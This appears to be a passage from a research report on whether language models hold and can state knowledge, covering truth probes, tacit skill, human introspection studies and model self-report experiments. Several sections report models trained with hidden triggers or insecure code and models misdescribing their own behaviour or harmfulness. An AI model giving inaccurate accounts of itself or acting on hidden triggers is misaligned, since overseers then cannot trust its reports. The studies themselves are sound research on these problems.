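2. They record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. They train a linear probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

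L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide afterwards which of the probe's two answers means "true".

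On average across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a model was prompted to answer wrongly.

The main objection is that many things besides truth come in consistent opposites. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe that follows the division has a loss of zero. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question. A probe can reach zero loss by giving 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ for "Banana" questions and doing the reverse for "Shed" questions. Many trained probes learned to separate the two words. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often predicted her opinion instead of the right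 answer. The proof covers probes of any shape, so it doesn't imply that a linear probe can follow every division, but in the experiments linear probes could follow both the added words and Alice's opinion. The Alice result is close to the human simulator, since the probe found what someone believed.

Labelled probes have done better in some tests of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when a prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on prompts without the name, then used them on prompts with it. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in ranking performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the answers and had created the errors themselves.

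In 2026, contrast-consistent search remains a way to find candidates for a model's knowledge, but a low loss does not establish that a candidate is something the model knows. Recent experiments have better controls, but they take their correct answers from Wikipedia, databases or logic, so they can't show whether a probe would translate or simulate in the vault case, where no trustworthy label exists.

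### Conditions for a belief

A probe may find an internal state that tracks the truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for treating such a state as similar to a belief, though the state doesn't have to satisfy each one perfectly.

1. *Accuracy.* The state should tend to match the truth on subjects that the model has good information about.
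2. *Coherence.* It should respect logical relations, so that a model does not represent a statement and its negation as both true.
3. *Uniformity.* The same kind of state should represent truth across different subjects.
4. *Use.* The model should rely on it to produce its output.

In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the two philosophers found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated versions of those statements, which violates coherence.

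Gekhman and colleagues' probe does fairly well on accuracy, since it ranked answers better than the model's output did. The Volvo example is evidence against coherence, because the probe scores "Volvo" at 0.080 and "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, though both are correct. This is only one example, but their definition also leaves out related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows it is in France. Results on four kinds of relation give some support to uniformity, but they provide little evidence about arithmetic, history or negated claims.

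The result is weakest as evidence that the model uses what the probe detected. A difference in ranking doesn't show this, and in the extreme cases the model never gave the right answer. Researchers could test for use by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's judgement of an answer changes. Until someone does, it is safer to say that the activations contain information about the right answer. To call that information knowledge in this report's sense, we would need evidence that it affects what the model does.

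### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Information that nobody has put into words can still be useful to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that strong players might not know.

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations, z⁺ and z⁻, along each.
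2. They looked for a direction v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ in every such comparison, with as few non-zero components as possible. Each direction is a candidate concept.
3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if this version then did better in other positions of the same kind.
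4. They compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games could account for better.

The third step is a control that most probing studies lack. A direction that separated the examples only by chance would probably not help another network choose moves in new positions.

Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last set than in the first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The players learned from positions and moves, with no concept stated in words. They may have gained a skill that they, like AlphaZero, couldn't state, so the transfer didn't make the knowledge explicit in Dummett's sense.

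### Putting an expert's skill into words

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to get such a statement from examples of human skill. They gave 320 tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, in which a child made a math mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked it to describe how the experts decided what to say. A typical result was a list of eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the student's effort and asking probing questions. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

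In the first test, GPT-4o wrote replies to mistakes in 122 new conversations, with or without a guide, and also scored the replies from 0 to 10. Replies written with the guide from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than those written with the interview guide, and 0.68 higher than the experts' own. In the second test, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies. Their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' when they had no guide. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview guide and disappeared with the guide from the conversations.

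GPT-4o did most of the scoring, but the main results held when xAI's Grok scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of 40. Their overall scores correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.71), but their usefulness scores correlated less well (0.54). An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not produce helpful guides.

Cho and colleagues take the results as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. But the guide drawn from the conversations may not state what the experts knew. GPT-4o without a guide scored only about 0.04 points below the experts, so the scores may not measure much of what makes them expert. The conversation guide's clearest advantage over the interview guide was in how caring the replies seemed, and the interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list. General teaching tips from a college website did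 as well overall as the conversation guide, although the conversation guide produced more useful replies.

In Quine's terms, the eight steps may fit the experts' behaviour without guiding it. A better test than whether the replies get higher marks would be whether someone who follows the steps makes the same choices as a particular expert in new cases, including unusual ones. The guide can still help novices if it fails this test.

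### Whether some skill cannot be written down

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no such guide could be complete. If readable rules fully described a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that such rules can't capture what makes language models better.

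Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng holds that no number of separate if-then rules can capture variables that continuously depend on one another. The sociologist Harry Collins disagreed about a similar skill, riding a bicycle. He thought science could in principle explain how people do it, but that riders can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation.

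The argument from expert systems is weak because it compares language models only with the rules that people managed to write by hand. It doesn't rule out better rules, perhaps written with a model's help. Continuous dependence doesn't prevent a written description either. Polanyi's rule for cyclists relates speed, imbalance and steering in one sentence, and Nanda and colleagues described most of a network's method of addition with a few cosines. Cheng is more persuasive about length. A language model is a finite set of numbers and instructions that someone could print, but nobody could use the printout as an explanation.

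Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a more ordinary reason why so much expertise stays unwritten, which is that writing it down takes more effort than people expect it to be worth. Programmers document a finished interface but not how they found the bugs, and doctors record a diagnosis but not the ones they rejected. If effort is the main obstacle, language models should help make much more of this expertise explicit by drafting it, provided that experts check the drafts. If Cheng is right, the drafts will stop improving well before a novice who follows them can match the expert. Cho and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it was brief and covered a single task. A harder test would use a skill with clear results, such as chess, and measure how much of a grandmaster's strength a player could gain from written advice alone.

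## Testing whether a model can state what it has learned

Checking whether someone has put a skill into words is easier if the experimenter invented the rule behind it. Reber did this in his artificial-grammar experiments, with rules that produced strings such as XMMXM. Volunteers first looked at such strings or memorised them. Reber told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, then asked them to pick out the grammatical ones from a new set. They were right about 60 to 80 per cent of the time but found it very hard to report any of the rules, as Dienes recounts in *Artificial grammar learning*.

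Lee Brooks showed in 1978 that people could sort strings just by their resemblance to ones they remembered, as MTTVT resembles MTTXV. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) argued that volunteers may judge by pairs of letters they consciously remember. If either explanation is right, a volunteer who can't state the grammar has no hidden knowledge of it. She may also leave out things she knows because she is unsure of them, or because she judged by resemblance and thinks the experimenter wants to hear about rules.

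### Asking people how sure they are

If experimenters ask a volunteer how confident she is after each answer, they don't need to identify what she has learned. Dienes's *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge* describes two tests for knowledge that people don't know they have.

- The *guessing criterion* uses only the answers that she calls guesses. If she does better than chance on them, she has knowledge that she is unaware of.
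- The *zero-correlation criterion* compares her confidence with her accuracy. If she is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, she can't tell when she knows something.

Suppose a volunteer judges 100 strings, half of them grammatical, with these invented results:

| Her description | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 26 | 14 |
| "Guess" | 39 | 21 |

She got 65 per cent of her guesses right, where chance is 50 per cent, so she has unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. A common measure for the second test is:

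P("sure" when right) − P("sure" when wrong) = 26/65 − 14/35 = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

She therefore has unconscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion too.

The guessing criterion can mislead because a cautious person may say "guess" even when she thinks she has some idea. Dienes answers that guesses seem to differ in kind from confident answers. When volunteers had to produce random numbers while judging strings, their confident answers became less accurate but their guesses did not.

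The zero-correlation criterion depends less on where a person draws the line between "guess" and "sure". But the correlation can also be zero if her "sure" answers come from conscious knowledge and her guesses from unconscious knowledge, and the two happen to be equally accurate. If she gives the same rating every time, the correlation cannot be calculated.

Both tests concern her *judgement knowledge* (knowing that a particular string is grammatical), not her *structural knowledge* (knowing what makes it grammatical). People can have the first without being able to state the second. Native speakers, for example, are often rightly certain that a sentence is wrong but can't say why.

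In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott asked about structural knowledge directly. They taught 25 volunteers one of two grammars and gave everyone the same test strings. Each string was grammatical under one grammar and ungrammatical under the other, so nobody could succeed by choosing strings that looked natural. After each answer, volunteers said whether it came from a guess, intuition, a rule they could state, or memory. They judged 64 per cent of the strings correctly and attributed 81 per cent of their answers to guessing or intuition. Even the answers they called guesses were right more often than chance.

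### From a working skill to a statement

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children often begin with a skill they can't explain and later recode it. In one of her experiments, children balanced blocks on a narrow bar, including some with a hidden weight at one end. Four- and five-year-olds balanced both kinds by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint, so they failed with the weighted ones. Eight- and nine-year-olds could balance both kinds.

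On her account, the middle group did worse because they had formed a simple theory that things balance in the middle, and trusted it over what they felt. The youngest children could use their knowledge only when balancing. Recoding that knowledge let other parts of the mind use it, and further recoding let children put it into words. Brook, in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, describes the result as a hierarchy of increasingly explicit and accessible representations.

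Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) argued in *The Cognizer's Innards* that the neural networks of the time reached only the first stage. A network's knowledge shaped its responses, but the network could not use it for any other purpose. They thought the later stages would require extending the basic design.

A network that could only balance simulated blocks could not answer questions about balancing. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, including writing sentences, so researchers can test whether it can state what it has learned. They train the model on examples that follow a rule, without ever stating the rule, and then ask it what the rule is.

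### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so, and every known city in the training set was at least 2,000 km away. The models saw about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. Four other tasks followed the same plan, and these were the results for GPT-3.5 without a chain of thought:

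| Training examples | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions from a hidden city | Which city is it? | Right 56% of the time |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | What does this function compute? | Could define most of the simple ones, but had trouble with more complex ones |
| Single flips of biased coins | How likely is heads? | Low accuracy |
| Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are they? | Poor, but above the baseline |
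| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | What is this hidden value? | Right value got 80% probability on average |

A model might answer "x + 14" whenever it is asked about a function, and so be right about one function by luck. Treutlein and colleagues therefore checked how often the model they tested gave each definition when asked about the other functions. A model that ignored the function's name would average at most one in 19 on this comparison.

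Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them. This worked less well than fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models probably weren't recalling examples and working out the rule when asked. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for facts stated outright, where prompting did better than fine-tuning. However, Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and they made no special effort to improve the prompts.

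The fine-tuned models could also use what they had inferred. When asked for a typical food of the hidden city, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent. They could also find a function's input from its output, although they had been trained only to find outputs from inputs. This is strong evidence against applying the 1993 claim to language models in general, because the models used the information to answer kinds of questions they had not been trained on.

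The coin results are closer to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described. The models were often wrong about a coin's bias, but those trained on a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time assigned more probability to the answer "0.8" than those trained on a 70 per cent coin. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 models. The models had implicit knowledge of the bias that they did not reliably state in their answers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the two were compared, but both are now old models.

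### Describing a habit of one's own

Models can also be tested on facts about themselves, such as their habits, rather than facts about the world, as with City 50337. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reply as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, fine-tuned on insecure computer code, could state that its code was insecure.

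A model can easily get a one-word answer right by chance, and training on risky choices might just make words about risk more likely. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran a harder test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated numerical weights, and the model could then report those weights with some accuracy.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with Qwen3, a family of open models. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one type of object. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes. His score for a machine x is:

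U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts attribute i on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the weight he gives it. Suppose there are only two attributes, with invented weights of −0.8 for noise and −0.3 for price. A quiet, expensive machine with noise at 0.2 and price at 0.9 scores −0.16 − 0.27 = −0.43. A louder, cheaper one with noise at 0.6 and price at 0.3 scores −0.48 − 0.09 = −0.57, so he buys the quiet one. The training data contained only such choices, not the weights behind them.

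The researchers then estimated the weights behind the model's choices and separately asked it for Samsa's weights. In an early saved version of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the stated weights hardly matched the choices (0.25). In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to follow the preferences before it could report them accurately, and it learned to report them without any training on reports. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's sequence, although the results show no decline like that of the children who got worse at balancing.

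Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting their preferences. The reason may be where in the network the preferences are stored. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-weight model, its reports were markedly better than when they trained later layers too. They suggest that a preference stored in a late layer comes too late to be used by the parts of the network that turn information into words. If so, some networks hold knowledge that isn't available to the rest of the network, as Clark and Karmiloff-Smith claimed, but this is because of where the knowledge is stored, and fixing it doesn't require a new kind of network.

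Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well. In each pair, one model could report its preferences and the other could not. They scored how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same components as the choices.

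### Training that gets in the way of a report

A model may fail to state a rule because the rule stops it from using the words needed to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. Some versions were trained on recipes that used substitutes, and others were rewarded for leaving the five ingredients out. When asked what they would cook with, both omitted all five for about 90 per cent of new dishes, up from 4 per cent before training.

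Agarwal then asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use that the model would avoid. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients. The versions trained on recipes named 0.16, and those trained with a reward named 0.07. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the training recipes didn't help.

But the trained models had also become worse at describing other people's cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes, compared with 36 per cent after training on recipes and 14 per cent after training with a reward. The models had apparently learned to avoid the words everywhere, but reporting that they avoid garlic requires mentioning garlic. A fairer test of whether they knew the rule would let them report it without using the suppressed words.

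Training can also produce what looks like a self-report in another way. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model's replies harmful on unrelated subjects. These models also rated themselves as more harmful, and across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harm.

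Vaugrante and colleagues interpret this as self-awareness, but a model trained to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because that looks like the wrong answer to a question about its character. The self-ratings also made corrective training look more effective than it was, particularly for the smaller models. The trivia models' average harm score fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

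### Training a model to report

Models often fail to describe what they have learned without help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave Qwen3 models habits such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. Models of every size described their habit less than 10 per cent of the time when asked general questions about their behaviour. The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on many models with different known habits, so that each model would describe its own. With the adapter, models with habits absent from its training described them correctly 37.7 per cent of the time at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3 per cent at 14 billion.

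The adapter can't have stored habits it never encountered, so the information must have come from the models it was attached to. This is good evidence that those models held the information in some form. It doesn't make the habit explicit knowledge of the original model, because the adapter changes the weights and so produces a different system, whereas prompting changes only the input.

Such reports can be wrong in their details. An adapter could get a larger Llama model, trained to answer harmful requests written in code, to report its willingness to answer them, but the reports never mentioned the code. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models often named a habit correctly but invented the condition that triggered it, such as a greeting in Spanish. Its scoring counts only whether the behaviour is right, so a report that gives the wrong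 trigger can still pass.

### Comparing a report with another model

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on self-knowledge. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical cannot replace measuring the probability it gives the sentence, because the two methods can disagree. Their comparison leaves open whether a model whose answers matched its probabilities would be reporting on itself. Two models trained on similar text will mostly give higher probabilities to the same sentences, and either could answer a question about grammar from general knowledge of the language. Its answers would then match its own probabilities without being based on them.

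Suppose model A's stated judgements agree with its own probabilities on 80 pairs of sentences out of 100. If those judgements also agree with model B's probabilities on 80 pairs, the match is no evidence that A has special access to its own probabilities. If they agree with B's on only 65, A may have some special access, provided that B is otherwise very similar. A much weaker B would match less well because it is worse at judging grammar. Song and colleagues therefore used near-identical models, and the most informative part of their result is that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model.

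The random weights in Plunkett's design serve the same purpose as the second model. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest Qwen3 models could predict their choices better than chance before any training on the characters, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the reports. A model can't use common sense to work out weights that a program drew at random.

*Strangers to Themselves* applies the control to behaviour in general. It covers nine kinds of test, including whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, and 12 model entries, some of them versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model predicted how its behaviour would vary across situations. The predictions had these average correlations with what the model did:

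| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

The last figure has an advantage, since averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. The comparison with AI agents in general does not have this problem, and it also showed no benefit from asking the model about itself. The wording did consistently lead models to predict less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

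The control is informative only where models differ. The study estimates how much of a model's behaviour is its own as:

share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r is nearly as large as c, the other models' behaviour accounts for almost everything, leaving little for self-knowledge to add. The share left unexplained was about 0.97 on some tests of whether models follow a company's policies while using tools, so the failure there can't be explained by a lack of model-specific behaviour to know about. However, those tests involved long interactions, and the model saw only the beginning of each.

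Training can produce an advantage on narrower questions. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues report that models trained to predict features of their own replies did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed the models' behaviour, the models' predictions changed too. *Strangers to Themselves* also reports improvement after training on a model's record of its own behaviour, but the training altered that behaviour, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

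### Stated confidence

When people want a model to report on its own knowledge, they most often want to know how confident it is. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, meaning that answers they rated 70 per cent likely to be right were right about 70 per cent of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Kadavath's team also trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

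Phalod compared small models' confidence in right and wrong answers, which is a form of the zero-correlation test. Confidence was a much better guide to correctness on school science than on common misconceptions. But Phalod, like Kadavath and colleagues, took confidence from a probability, so these results don't show how sure the models would have said they were if asked.

*Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict their own accuracy across different subjects. When they were given only a description, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their results, close to none. When they saw the exact questions, it rose to 0.43. The human test would count that as some awareness of what they knew, but predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.40 with the results, and the average of other models' predictions had one of 0.62. Mostly the same subjects are hard for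 all models, with only about 4 per cent of the variation specific to each model, so a model can predict its results fairly well by judging how difficult the questions are.

Suppose a model calls 200 of its answers to four-choice questions guesses but gets 90 right, or 45 per cent where chance is 25. By the guessing criterion, it has some information about the answers that its stated confidence leaves out. The criterion has a different weakness when researchers apply it to models, because fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I'm only guessing" out of politeness, or never to say it. One Llama model predicted that it would give in to pressure 0 per cent of the time on every subject, so its predictions had no variation to compare with its behaviour.

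Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model to rank its answers from most to least certain, so that it can't rate them all alike. They should then have a similar model rank the same answers by how likely the first model is to be right. If the second ranking is just as accurate, the first model may only have recognised which questions are difficult.

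## Testing whether a model can explain how it reached an answer

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced the computation inside the model and found two calculations running in parallel.

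- A rough calculation used the approximate sizes of the numbers. It added something near 36 to something near 60 and put the sum near 92.
- An exact calculation used only the last digits. It looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's explanation was partly right, since the model had memorised the sums of single digits as people do, but none of the steps the researchers traced carried a 1.

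To trace the steps, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, recorded which ones influenced which, and checked the result by altering the original model. The component for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helped the model work out when a journal published a given volume. The model dated volume 36 of one journal to 1995 (1959 + 36), but when they swapped in the component for adding two numbers that end in 9, it gave 1998. The component is therefore a common cause of answers in very different texts, as a tacit rule should be. They say that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

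Other models seem to add differently, but not by the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much like the small network that added on a circle.

Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method. The question may also have been ambiguous. People asked "How did you get that?" sometimes respond by showing that the answer is right, and the school method does that.

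### People who give the wrong reasons

People also give wrong explanations for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen by the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

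In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide", but they explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would make such choices. Their best evidence was that people who had only heard about an experiment named much the same causes as the participants did. If the common theory is right, the explanation is right too, but the person didn't need to observe her own mind to give it.

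Another interpretation of the stocking experiment is that a shopper who examined the pairs from left to right may really have judged the last one to have the best knit. She would then be right about her judgement and wrong only about what had influenced it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report what they are thinking about, but doubted reports about the processes that produce a thought.

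### What a good explanation requires

These cases suggest three conditions for treating a model's report about its own processing as self-knowledge.

1. *Accuracy.* The report must be correct.
2. *Dependence.* It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network is right, but it would probably say so because of its training even if it had never examined anything inside itself.
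3. *Privacy.* Someone who could see only the model's behaviour must not be able to give the same report. A model that has mentioned the sea in every reply can infer from its own text that something is pushing it towards the sea, but so can its reader.

The explanation of 36 + 59 fails the accuracy criterion. It probably fails the other two criteria as well, because anyone who learned addition at school could have given it.

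A report can meet these conditions and still describe very little of what happened. Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner distinguished degrees of explicitness in *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999). They call information explicit when part of a system represents it in its own right, even if the system cannot state it, so their usage differs from this report's. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" on a screen.

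1. *The content.* A viewer may represent only butter. Related words such as "bread" then become easier for her to recognise, though she doesn't represent anything as having appeared.
2. *Its being a fact.* She may represent that the word really was on the screen, as opposed to something she imagined.
3. *Her attitude to it.* She may also represent that she saw the word, or that she is only guessing.

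On this account, each degree includes the ones before it. A person needs all three to explain how she reached an answer. She has to represent a consideration, treat it as something that really played a part, and represent herself as having relied on it. In the addition example, the researchers found components for the content "ends in 5", but nothing to suggest that the model represented itself as having used the last digits.

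### Predicting one's own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues tested privacy by asking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked a model, for example, whether its reply would be odd or even if asked to continue a certain number series, or what the second letter of its reply would be. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

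The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting Llama. The fine-tuning that changed the models' behaviour also changed their predictions, although the training data contained no descriptions of the new behaviour. This is evidence that the predictions depend on the behaviour they describe.

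The researchers suggest that a model may predict its reply by working it out internally and then checking a property of it, such as whether a number is even. If so, the prediction depends on the process that produces the reply, a process that other models lack. However, models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not improve their performance on related tests of self-awareness.

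Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, so Llama's advantage might come from differences between the two models rather than introspection. The shift in predictions after fine-tuning is harder to explain this way, but a near-identical model, like those in Song and colleagues' grammar tests, would still be a better comparison than GPT-4o.

Even a perfect score on self-prediction would not show whether a model can explain how it added 36 and 59. A model that works out its reply in advance can predict that it will say 95, and that the number will be odd, without representing how it adds. In Dienes and Perner's terms, self-prediction requires a model to represent a fact about its output but not its attitude to anything that led to that output.

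### Detecting a planted concept

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore put known states into the models himself, in experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published in 2025).

1. He recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average for many other words, which left a list of numbers v that stood for dust.
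2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he added the concept to its activations h at one layer, changing them to h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. Another language model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to report an injected thought, name the right concept, report the detection before using the word itself, and make sense.

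At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with 50 random words. In 100 trials with no injected thought, it never claimed to detect one. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

An injected concept might push a model towards saying yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. He also considered that the model might claim a detection because doing so let it mention the injected word. When he told the model it could name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

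Successful trials do well on all three conditions because the model named the right concept, the prompt was the same with and without the injection, and the model detected the injection before writing anything that would have given the concept away. But the model may invent other details in its report. When it describes an injected thought as intense or intrusive, researchers have nothing to compare the description with.

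In a related experiment, a model's report depended on its internal state but was still wrong. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word, even though he had written it. Like the shoppers, the model gave a plausible but incorrect explanation for a choice.

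### Replications and criticisms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the detection experiment with many prompts and again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model learned the task and could then name injected concepts that were absent from its training.

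Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the result in large open models but found that the models often detected an anomaly and could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting an anomaly without identifying it does not fit easily with Dienes and Perner's account, in which someone who represents her attitude to a content must also represent the content. The model may represent only that something is unusual, which would be enough to answer yes but would provide very little of an explanation.

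Noticing an anomaly may also be easy. Ely Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can bias models towards answering yes, so Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) avoided a yes-or-no question in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers.

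| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

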